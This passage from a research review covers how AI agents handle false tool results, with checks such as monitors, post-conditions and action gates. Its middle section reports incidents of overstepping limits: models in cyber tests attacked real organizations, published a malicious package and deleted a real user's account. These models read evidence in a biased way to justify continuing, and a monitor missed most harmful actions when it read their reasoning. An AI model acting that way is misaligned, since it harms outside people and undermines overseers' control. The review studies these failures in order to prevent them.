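Other studies had mixed results with similar instructions.

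- Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never make up values. Fabrication after a denied permission fell from 15% to 6%, but after partial data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed missing rows doesn't know that the instruction applies.
- Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 60.6% of well-formed wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.
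- In *ToolGate*, a tool falsely reported that an object was absent from an image. A sceptical prompt restored some of the agent's confidence that the object was there, but not all of it.

Sun and colleagues had more success with a short disclaimer about possible errors. Kraishan points out that their models judged a single result when asked, whereas an agent has to notice the error during a longer task.

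### Labels on search results

A provider could instead label each result with its source or reliability. Yang and colleagues added such labels to false search results and told the models to consider them. Average adoption was 75.4% without labels, 74.9% when reliability was labeled "high" and 70.3% when it was labeled "low". Averages were between 71.1% and 72.4% whether the label named Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none of the average changes was statistically significant.

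By contrast, the provenance labels in the study by Jiao and colleagues prevented most unjustified claims. Models in that study could respond to a label by describing the claim as poorly supported. Yang and colleagues required a short final answer, and every search result supported the same false answer, so a model that acted on the "low" label could do little except answer from memory or refuse.

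Every labelled result in this test was false, so the test doesn't show how many correct answers an agent would lose if a provider mislabelled a true result "low". The provider also needs independent evidence about reliability to assign the labels.

### Training and steering

Yang and colleagues also trained three models to resist false search results, using several standard methods.

- **Imitation.** Training on successful runs, including some where a model had resisted a false result, raised GPT-OSS 20B's adoption rate by 9.7 points and lowered its accuracy with correct results by 8.9 points.
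- **Preference training.** The models learned from pairs of responses to the same false result, one resisting it and one adopting it. Adoption fell by 1.1 to 4.8 points, and only the largest change was clearly distinguishable from zero.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Rewarding correct answers after both true and false results kept accuracy nearly unchanged, but adoption fell for only one of the three models.

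The training sets were small, with 258 example runs for imitation and 327 preference pairs, so the results are weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve. The example runs came from Qwen3 30B, which may be why imitation reduced accuracy more in the other two models. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration improved, including in noisy web searches. Such an agent may still accept a false result, but its stated confidence would give the user some warning.

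**Activation steering** changes a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. Yang and colleagues averaged the activations after corrupted results and after correct ones, and took the difference as a direction v of length 1. They then replaced each activation vector h with

h′ = h + αdv,

where d is the distance between the two averages along v and α sets the strength. A positive α moves the activations towards those that follow corrupted results, in the hope that the model will treat the result with more suspicion. They tested this on 100 arithmetic problems.

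| Model | Strength α | Accuracy, correct results | Adoption, false results | Accuracy, false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 100% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 | 99% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 100% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.25 | 99% | 42% | 29% |
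| GPT-OSS 20B | 1 | 87% | 31% | 27% |

Mild steering helped Qwen3 30B, although it improved accuracy by only six problems. With full-strength steering, the model adopted almost no false numbers, but it also answered almost nothing correctly, even when the tool worked. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) argues for checking what a redirected decision changes to, as well as the task score. Here, many decisions changed from one wrong answer to another, or to no answer.

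Steering also gives better evidence than a probe about what the activations do. Reversing the direction at a strength of 0.25 raised Qwen3 30B's adoption rate from 58% to 86%, so the direction influences whether this model accepts a result. But it doesn't seem to represent disbelief in every model. With Gemma 4 31B, reversing the direction at a strength of 0.5 left adoption about the same and raised accuracy when results were false from 17% to 36%.

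### Declaring the purpose of a call

A runtime could also require an agent to state the purpose of each command before running it. In one proposed design, the agent chooses one of seven purposes, such as collecting information, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work or changing something, and adds a short reason. To test a hypothesis, it must state what it believes and what result would refute it. For the logarithm, it might write that it expects a value just above 7 and that anything over 8 would refute this. If the tool then returned 9.87, the log would show the contradiction even if the agent ignored it.

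A working prototype of the design has been demonstrated on two small programming tasks. The demonstrations had no comparison group, so they can't show whether declaring a purpose makes agents less likely to adopt false results. An agent can also write a plausible reason for a bad command, and the declarations make every call longer.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tested a related method with embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings. The agent predicts the outcome of an action, compares it with what it observes and updates its beliefs. Task success improved on three benchmarks. But the method addresses agents that keep old beliefs despite new observations, so it may not help when the observation itself is false.

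### Why studies of reasoning disagree

Evidence conflicts on whether letting a model reason at length before it acts helps. Yang and colleagues found that, with all three tools, the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models adopted fewer plausible false values than the non-reasoning versions. For the 235B model, adoption fell from 75.7% to 57.7% with web search and from 37.9% to 19.2% with the code executor. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than non-reasoning models from the same families.

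Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study measured. Kraishan's judge relied on what the agent wrote after a result, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as not noticing. Reasoning models may be especially likely to do this because they can work through a problem in their reasoning and leave it out of the message, as the Qwen models in the first table did. Kraishan's reasoning models also changed their next action after a fault 10.4 points more often than the other models, which would make sense if some of them noticed more than they reported. Kraishan suggests instead that extra reasoning helps models find another action more than it helps them check results. The reasoning models still recovered about as often as the others.

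The studies also made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none. Kraishan's prompt told every agent to work step by step, so even the non-reasoning models could reason in writing, and the study measured the effect of additional reasoning. The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points. For Claude, it disappeared in one of the statistical analyses. The DeepSeek reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

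Without written reasoning, agents in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues still answered correctly about 45.5% of the time, but their rate of honest failures fell from 37.1% to 28.9%. Reasoning apparently led some agents to admit failure when they would otherwise have made up an answer, but it didn't help them find the right one.

Whether a model can notice a wrong result also depends on the task. It can estimate a logarithm by reasoning, and it may remember a fact that contradicts a search result. It has much less to check against when a trading system returns a plausible but wrong balance. Even with partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52% when agents did not write out their reasoning, so some truncated results must have contained clues that agents could find by reasoning. When a result contains no such clue, the agent has to make another observation.

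## Judging whether the environment is real or simulated

A tool result can be accurate and complete and still mislead an agent that is wrong about where the result comes from. This happened to several Claude models in 2026 while Anthropic was testing their hacking skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret text, the flag, on another machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner company's test environment had given them access, and they broke into the systems of real organizations while searching for the flag.

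Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, in seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. None of the prompts listed the systems that belonged to the exercise. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released models, which is normal in tests of this kind.

An agent in this position has three questions to answer.

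- **Is this real?** The agent may be on the public internet or in a simulation of it.
- **Am I authorized?** The people who set the task may have no right to let the agent act on this system.
- **What if I am wrong?** If the agent has misjudged its situation, its next action could harm somebody.

Companies hire security testers to attack real systems, so a real target can be authorized. An exercise can also put parts of a simulated network off limits. The three models that Anthropic studied in depth went wrong in different places.

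| Model | Is this real? | Am I authorized? | What if I am wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No, it is a simulation | Yes, because everything simulated is part of the exercise | Gave a 5% chance that the target was real when asked, but carried on |
| Internal research model | No, it is a replica of the internet (later: yes) | Yes, until it recognized a real company | Ran tests first, and stopped once it changed its mind |
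| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes, because the company must be taking part | Hardly considered it |

### Mythos 5

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30 of about 1,880. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. It published the package more than 1,300 actions later, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it.

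The model considered early on that its environment might be real. At action 81 it remarked that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives two reasons for this decision. The model didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct. The date was also poor evidence of a simulation, because people use models for months or years after their training data ends, so a model should expect the date on a real computer to be later than its training data.

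Mythos 5 never properly revisited the question of whether the internet was real, and it ran no systematic test to find out. When real security scanners installed its package, it misidentified them as scripted actors in the exercise. In five places, it noted that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real.

### The internal research model

The second model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, did run tests. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. It then spent about 50,000 tokens trying to work out where it was. One certificate exactly matched the published fingerprint of the real authority, which was evidence that it was on the real internet. But a well-known public storage site was missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast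 for its indirect connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

No further test could have refuted the conclusion that the internet was simulated, because a perfect replica would be indistinguishable from the real one. The conclusion therefore needed some other support. It isn't plausible that somebody copied the whole internet for one exercise, and a misconfigured network is a much more ordinary explanation.

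The model then broke into a neighbouring system, which it thought was a target meant for other competitors. About 600 actions after its tests, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

To test how reliable this correction was, the researchers used **resampling**. They restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing what it had seen, and recorded what it did next. When they restarted it from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of runs. The rate fell to 0% when they replaced the company's name with an invented one, and rose to 100% when they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. The real name therefore helped, but the model rarely inferred from it that the situation was real.

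A low rate in one stretch doesn't show how long the attack would have lasted. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

If the decisions depend on one another, as they would if the model kept rereading its own earlier justifications, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know how much the decisions depend on one another.

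### Opus 4.7

In Opus 4.7's exercise, the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. After about 1,800 actions against the intended target, the model found the real company's web application. It noted in its reasoning that the website and its users were real but attacked anyway, downloading user data and deleting an account. The model made the same mistake in four runs of the exercise.

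The researchers later cut the transcript at various points, inserted a question and sampled the model's answers. Opus 4.7 said that the target was a real operating company 89% of the time, and that it had authorization 75% of the time. In one answer it put the probability that it was authorized at 95%, reasoning that taking part in the exercise was itself the authorization. When the researchers then asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission.

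So Opus 4.7 could answer the question correctly but rarely raised it. Its reasoning included doubts about ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of resampled runs. The next table shows how often the model acted against the real site after different edits to the transcript.

| Edit to the transcript | Any action against the site | Changes, scans or attempts to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
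| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already believed it. Evidence about permission made a large one.

An early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption in the fourth incident. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps. It raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody unrelated in only 1%. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the other three.

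### The same results without the context

The researchers tested whether the models would have recognized the real internet if they had looked at the evidence afresh. They showed tool results from the incidents, one at a time, to new instances of the same model. Each instance had to judge whether a result came from a real or a simulated system, without seeing the rest of the transcript.

| Model | Judged real by new instances | Described as real during the run |
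|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model, during its tests | 66% | 31% |

The gap for Mythos 5 is large, but the two figures measure different things. The new instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model did not always comment on whether a result looked real. It said nothing about this in 27% of cases and described the result as simulated in 72%. The internal research model gives a fairer comparison because it was studying this question at the time and took a position on all but 7% of the results.

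The new instances also lacked the prompt that denied internet access, and an agent should take such a briefing into account. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds of "real" afterwards = odds of "real" before × r,

where r is how many times as likely a result is on the real internet as in a simulation. Suppose the briefing makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet. After one result with r = 2, the odds are 2 to 99, so the agent should still believe that it is in a simulation, though a little less firmly. After ten independent results of this strength, the odds are 1,024 to 99, and the probability of being on the real internet is about 91%.

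The briefing can therefore explain why Mythos 5 dismissed one early sign, but not easily why the model grew more certain that the environment was simulated as further signs arrived. When the researchers paused the transcript shortly after the model decided to publish the package and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time of publication.

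The model's own earlier reasoning may have sustained its belief. After the runtime replaced the long transcript with a summary for the second time, the share jumped back to about 40%, although a summary contains no new evidence. But the first replacement had the opposite effect, so this is only a hint.

### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the target was simulated, it should have attacked less when that belief weakened. The researchers tested this by resampling from action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan. In about 11% of runs from the original transcript, the model's reasoning mentioned that the target might be real. That share rose to 88% when the researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details. Yet the model continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without the added signs.

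"Might be real" can mean a very small probability, so in some of these runs the model may have thought the chance too small to matter. That would be more a failure to weigh the possible harm than a failure to read the evidence. When the researchers asked afterwards about effects on real people or systems, the added signs raised the rate of acknowledgement only from 10% to 17%, with wide margins of error.

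The model behaved differently when it was certain the environment was real. When one line of a tool result stated explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The model also seems to have continued partly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a user message restricting it to systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the message came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did.

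The model's answers about risk were also unstable. At action 81, it put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% without new evidence. When challenged in this way after admitting some chance of harm, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It also acknowledged harm more often when told that operators wouldn't read the answer (27% compared with 13%).

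### False briefing or biased reasoning

In July 2026, Anthropic first attributed the incidents to honest error, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt had given the models false information, and designers of such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target didn't prove anything was wrong. In late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the models might have interpreted the evidence in ways that let them keep their original belief. By September, Anthropic had concluded that **biased reasoning** played a part, meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing. It also found recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

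The July account relied heavily on what the models had written in their reasoning. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said it believed. The resampling experiments and the new instances gave Anthropic evidence that didn't depend on the models' explanations.

A separate incident further weakens the first explanation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model attacked the maintainer of a software project who had nothing to do with the test, and described the people it targeted as invented "personas". A false denial of internet access can't have caused the model to mistake real people for invented ones in this case.

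*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the incident with simulated tool results. The researchers edited the summary from which the model resumed work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

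Some of Mythos 5's reasoning was plainly invalid. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file is weak evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been confused, it would probably have made some errors in the other direction too.

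None of this shows that Mythos 5 knowingly lied. People can reason in a biased way without noticing, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can invent content, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

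Training may have contributed. Many training environments are simulations, so a model might learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying the environment was simulated, which was true during training. Anthropic had also removed some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), a version of Mythos 5 trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic considers the removal a mistake but hasn't identified a single root cause.

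Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the reasoning behind them, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results.

Most of this analysis comes from the company that built the models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff, but it doesn't appear to have published findings as of early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, covers a different document and relies on that document alone.

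### Newer models

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

These figures are hard to interpret because in every harmful run the model wrote that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake, and this time the models were right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 drew that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do harm once they had drawn it. But a model that behaves badly only in simulations is safe only if it can reliably recognize them, and the original incidents give reason to doubt this. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking harmful behaviour in a test seriously even when the model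 writes that it is in a simulation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for the results to be reliable. More broadly, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems appear to be weakening.

### Acting on a small chance

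As with the refund emails, an agent can compare expected costs without first settling what is true. Let p be the probability that a target is real and unauthorized, L the loss if the agent attacks such a target, and G the cost of stopping when the target was only part of an exercise. Continuing has the lower expected cost only if

pL < (1 − p)G.

Suppose an attack on a real company does $100,000 of damage, and repeating an abandoned exercise costs $200. The first three rows below use probabilities that the models gave. The 25% is Opus 4.7's average estimate of the probability that its target was a real company unrelated to the exercise, and the 5% and 1% come from Mythos 5's answers at action 81.

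| Chance of harming an outsider | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $25,000 | $150 |
| 5% | $5,000 | $190 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $198 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $200 |

The two options are equally good if the probability that the environment is real is about 0.2%. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate of that probability from 5% to 1%, but both figures are above 0.2%, so it was wrong to continue even if the 1% estimate was correct.

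An agent can use this calculation without abandoning every exercise over a small chance of harm, which would make the exercises useless. In the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, six ended in an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. If an agent starts with that probability, continuing has an expected cost of about $4, so it should begin the exercise as asked. Reaching the break-even point of 0.2% takes evidence about 47 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Four independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet, would be enough, since 3⁴ = 81. The starting figure is rough, because some runs may have had internet access without any intrusion.

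The calculation's weakness is that a biased agent also supplies a biased p. Mythos 5 argued its estimate down from 5% to 1% and could have argued it below 0.2% just as easily. Operators can reduce this risk by setting limits that don't depend on the agent's estimate. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a misconfigured network allows access, the instruction still applies, but the statement about access becomes false and may lead the agent to doubt what it sees.

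An agent also needs a working way to stop. In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the runtime blocked the command. It tried to quit seven more times and attacked outside systems between attempts. Anthropic later resampled the internal research model with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty. In every run that began when its target disappeared, the model quit within four turns. In runs that began later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

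## Checking a result against the world

An agent can correctly identify the system it is working with and still get a wrong result from it. Some checks compare the result with fixed rules or with text already in the transcript. These take little compute, but they can't reveal an error that doesn't show in the transcript. Other checks require a new observation, which takes at least one more tool call.

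In the revenue example, suppose the database holds six orders, worth $14,000, $10,000, $8,000, $7,500, $5,250 and $4,000. They add up to $48,750. The agent receives only the first three rows and reports $32,000.

### Checks on the result itself

- **Format checks** test whether a result has the expected form, for example whether every amount is a number. This would catch an error page that arrived in place of the data. It misses any wrong value in the right form, and the three rows all pass.
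- **Range checks** test whether a value lies within plausible limits. If monthly revenue is normally between $40,000 and $60,000, a total of $32,000 raises an alarm. With limits of $20,000 and $100,000 it passes. Narrow limits catch more errors but also flag a month in which sales really were poor.
- **Consistency checks** compare two values that should agree, such as the total and the sum of the regional totals. They miss an error that affects both values. If the agent calculated both from the same three rows, they agree.
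- **Recomputation** repeats a calculation, usually in code. It would catch an agent that added the three amounts and got $23,000. It misses wrong or missing inputs, because the three amounts add up to $32,000 every time.

The agent could also query the database for the number of orders it holds. The count is six, which doesn't match the three rows in the transcript. This is still a consistency check, but it compares the transcript with a new observation. It detects missing rows only if they were lost after leaving the database. If a branch office never uploaded its orders, the count matches the rows, and the agent needs a source outside the database, such as the company's bank deposits.

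### The Monitor

Kaynar and colleagues combined several of these checks in a Monitor, made up of a second model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and some ordinary code. They added it to the agents in their fault-injection experiment. Once an error has appeared in the trace, the Monitor reviews every later step and can send the agent up to five corrections per run, such as an instruction to stop repeating a call that will always fail. When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor applies four checks.

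1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none of them appears there, the Monitor rejects the answer.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, such as "I have calculated the revenue", the Monitor asks the agent to state its result and then checks again.
3. **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match. This happens before any rejection for lack of grounding, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
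4. **Drift.** A model checks whether the answer addresses the question. An agent might report the number of orders, for example, when the user asked for revenue.

The agent can revise a rejected answer and submit it once more, so a mistaken rejection doesn't have to cost a correct answer.

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
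| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Monitor without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

Fabrication fell for all four agents. The two Llama models had the largest gains in correct answers, with the smaller one rising from 19% to 39%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the four checks, because the Monitor uses a stronger model than any of the agents, and its corrections during a run may have led weaker agents to approaches they would not have found on their own.

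Those corrections also account for most of the Monitor's model calls. The Monitor made an average of 6.4 calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. The four final checks need at most one call.

In an early version, the Monitor asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the model was judging correctness with no way to verify it. It could read the trace but not the files and databases, so it had to go by how plausible the answer seemed. Checking whether "50,000" appears in any tool result is much easier, and code can do it. But for some tasks that asked for a derived figure, such as a converted total, the code's recomputation step compared the answer with the wrong quantity and rejected correct answers.

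The $32,000 answer passes all four checks. It states a value, so the Monitor doesn't trigger a restatement. The code adds $14,000, $10,000 and $8,000, gets the same total and accepts the answer as grounded. The agent was asked for revenue and reported revenue, so there is no drift. The checks use only the rows in the trace, so they can't detect that other rows are missing.

When a tool returned partial data, the full Monitor reduced the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift check, the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no Monitor. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because a truncated result contains no error to trigger it.

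### When a search finds nothing

An agent can point to a duplicate invoice it has found, but has nothing to show when it reports that there are none. The essay *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* describes an agent that searched a chat workspace for evidence of an event, found no messages and told the user that the event never happened. The event had happened, but the query had a person's display name in a field that required an ID, and the service returned an empty list instead of an error.

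An agent can expose this kind of fault with a **control query**, a search for a record it knows exists, sent through the same filter as the original search. The essay illustrates this with four messages.

| Message | Channel | Date | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| M01 | CH01 | January 2 | alpha |
| M02 | CH02 | January 2 | alpha |
| M03 | CH01 | January 3 | beta |
| M04 | CH01 | January 4 | alpha |

A search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on January 3 correctly returns nothing. To test that result, the agent runs a control search for "beta" with the same channel and date, which should return M03. If the control also returns nothing, the filter is broken and the first result can't be trusted. A search for "alpha" with no filter isn't a useful control, because it would return three messages even if the date filter were broken. The agent in the chat workspace made this mistake when it left the faulty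 part of the filter out of its control query, which then passed.

The value of a control depends on how often filters break. Suppose the event is as likely as not to have happened, 10% of filters are broken and return nothing, and a working search finds an existing message 95% of the time. An empty result then leaves a probability of

0.145 / (0.145 + 1) ≈ 13%

that the message exists, where 0.145 = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 is the chance of finding nothing when there is something to find. A successful control rules out the broken filter and lowers the probability to 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 5%.

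The remaining 5% covers errors that the control misses. The message may use different words from the query, or be in a place the search doesn't cover. The file search tool ripgrep, for example, normally skips hidden files, so finding a known match in a visible file doesn't show that the search would find one in a hidden file. The output may also be incomplete. Another of the agent's searches in the chat workspace produced so much text that the runtime saved it to a file, and the agent reached its conclusion without opening it.

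### Reading back after a write

An agent can check a change it made by reading the record afterwards. If it issues a $300 refund and then finds no refund on the account, the write failed, even if the tool returned a success message. Reading back misses changes in places the agent doesn't look, such as a second refund on another account. It can also return old data, because many systems keep several copies of a database and take time to update them all.

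A **post-condition** makes the check more precise. It is a statement about the world that must hold if the action succeeded. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write it as a function C(S′) of the state S′ after the action, equal to 1 if all the expected effects are present and 0 otherwise. For recording an invoice, their post-condition is

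C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is correct] ∧ [its amount is correct],

where ∧ means "and". A check for the row alone would accept a write that stopped halfway and left the amount blank.

Mansoor and colleagues use post-conditions to decide whether to repeat an action after an unclear reply, such as a timeout.

1. The runtime sends the action with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it.
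2. If the reply is a clear success or failure, the runtime passes it on.
3. If the reply is unclear, the runtime waits and then checks the post-condition, using only calls that read.
4. If the post-condition holds, the runtime reports success. If it doesn't, the runtime sends the action again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the runtime waits and checks again.

The test used a Gemini Flash-Lite model in a simulated environment, with 25 runs per condition. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. When faults were most frequent, 72% of runs without the method duplicated an action, compared with 20% of runs with it. For the invoice task, duplicates fell from 76% to 20%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the other agents were instructed to retry without checking. Some of the remaining duplicates may have come from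 outdated reads, which make a completed action look as if it had failed.

In a separate test, agents that checked the post-condition but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time. Agents that checked and then retried if necessary succeeded about 72% of the time, and those that retried without checking about 58%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking.

A post-condition checks only what its author included. At the highest fault level, every customer activation with the new method counted as a success, although a fifth of the runs contained a duplicate action. The published post-condition for this task requires an active status and an activation time but doesn't count the welcome messages.

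### Checks before an action

Some mistakes are hard to undo, so it is better to check before acting. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline from an updated version of tau-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that its written policy forbids, so an agent on GPT-4o mini could cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported a problem.

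The researchers added small programs called gates between the agent and the tools. When the agent proposes a change, a gate reads the database and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject.

With four gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a second set of runs with different random seeds. The share of tasks the agent would complete five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, as one would expect if the gates caused it.

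In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without gates handled this correctly in at most one of 16 runs. Agents with gates did so in all 16, because the cancellation gate checks the booking record in the database rather than the customer's claims. Honest and dishonest customers are an example of the look-alike states described earlier, and reading the record distinguishes them.

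The gates varied widely in quality. The researchers assessed the four gates, and a fifth they had considered, by comparing each rejected call with a correct solution to the task.

| Rule the gate enforces | Calls rejected | Rejected correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Follow the restrictions on basic economy fares | 18 | 15 |
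| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes and two forbidden ones. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. A program applies its rule the same way every time, so it repeats any mistake in the rule.

A correct rejection doesn't guarantee success either. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Gates also add little when the tools enforce the policy themselves. In a simulated shop with such tools, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates, a difference that could be due to chance, and a bug in one gate explains much of it. The newer GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes at the airline, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once. They also developed and tested the gates on the same set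 of tasks, and didn't test whether repeating the rules in the prompt would have worked as well.

Checks of this kind can be very fast. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker that examines shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) before an agent runs them. It tests whether the syntax is valid, whether the named program exists and whether that program's help text lists the chosen options. It caught 95.8% of 7,944 invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, and it typically took 2.55 milliseconds per command.

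Four out of five commands in this test were invalid, far more than an ordinary agent would probably write. If 200 of 10,000 commands were invalid, the program would catch about 192 of them and flag 980 valid ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. The checks for valid syntax and for whether the called program exists caught half of the invalid commands and never flagged a valid one. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands that fail those two checks and only warning about unfamiliar options.

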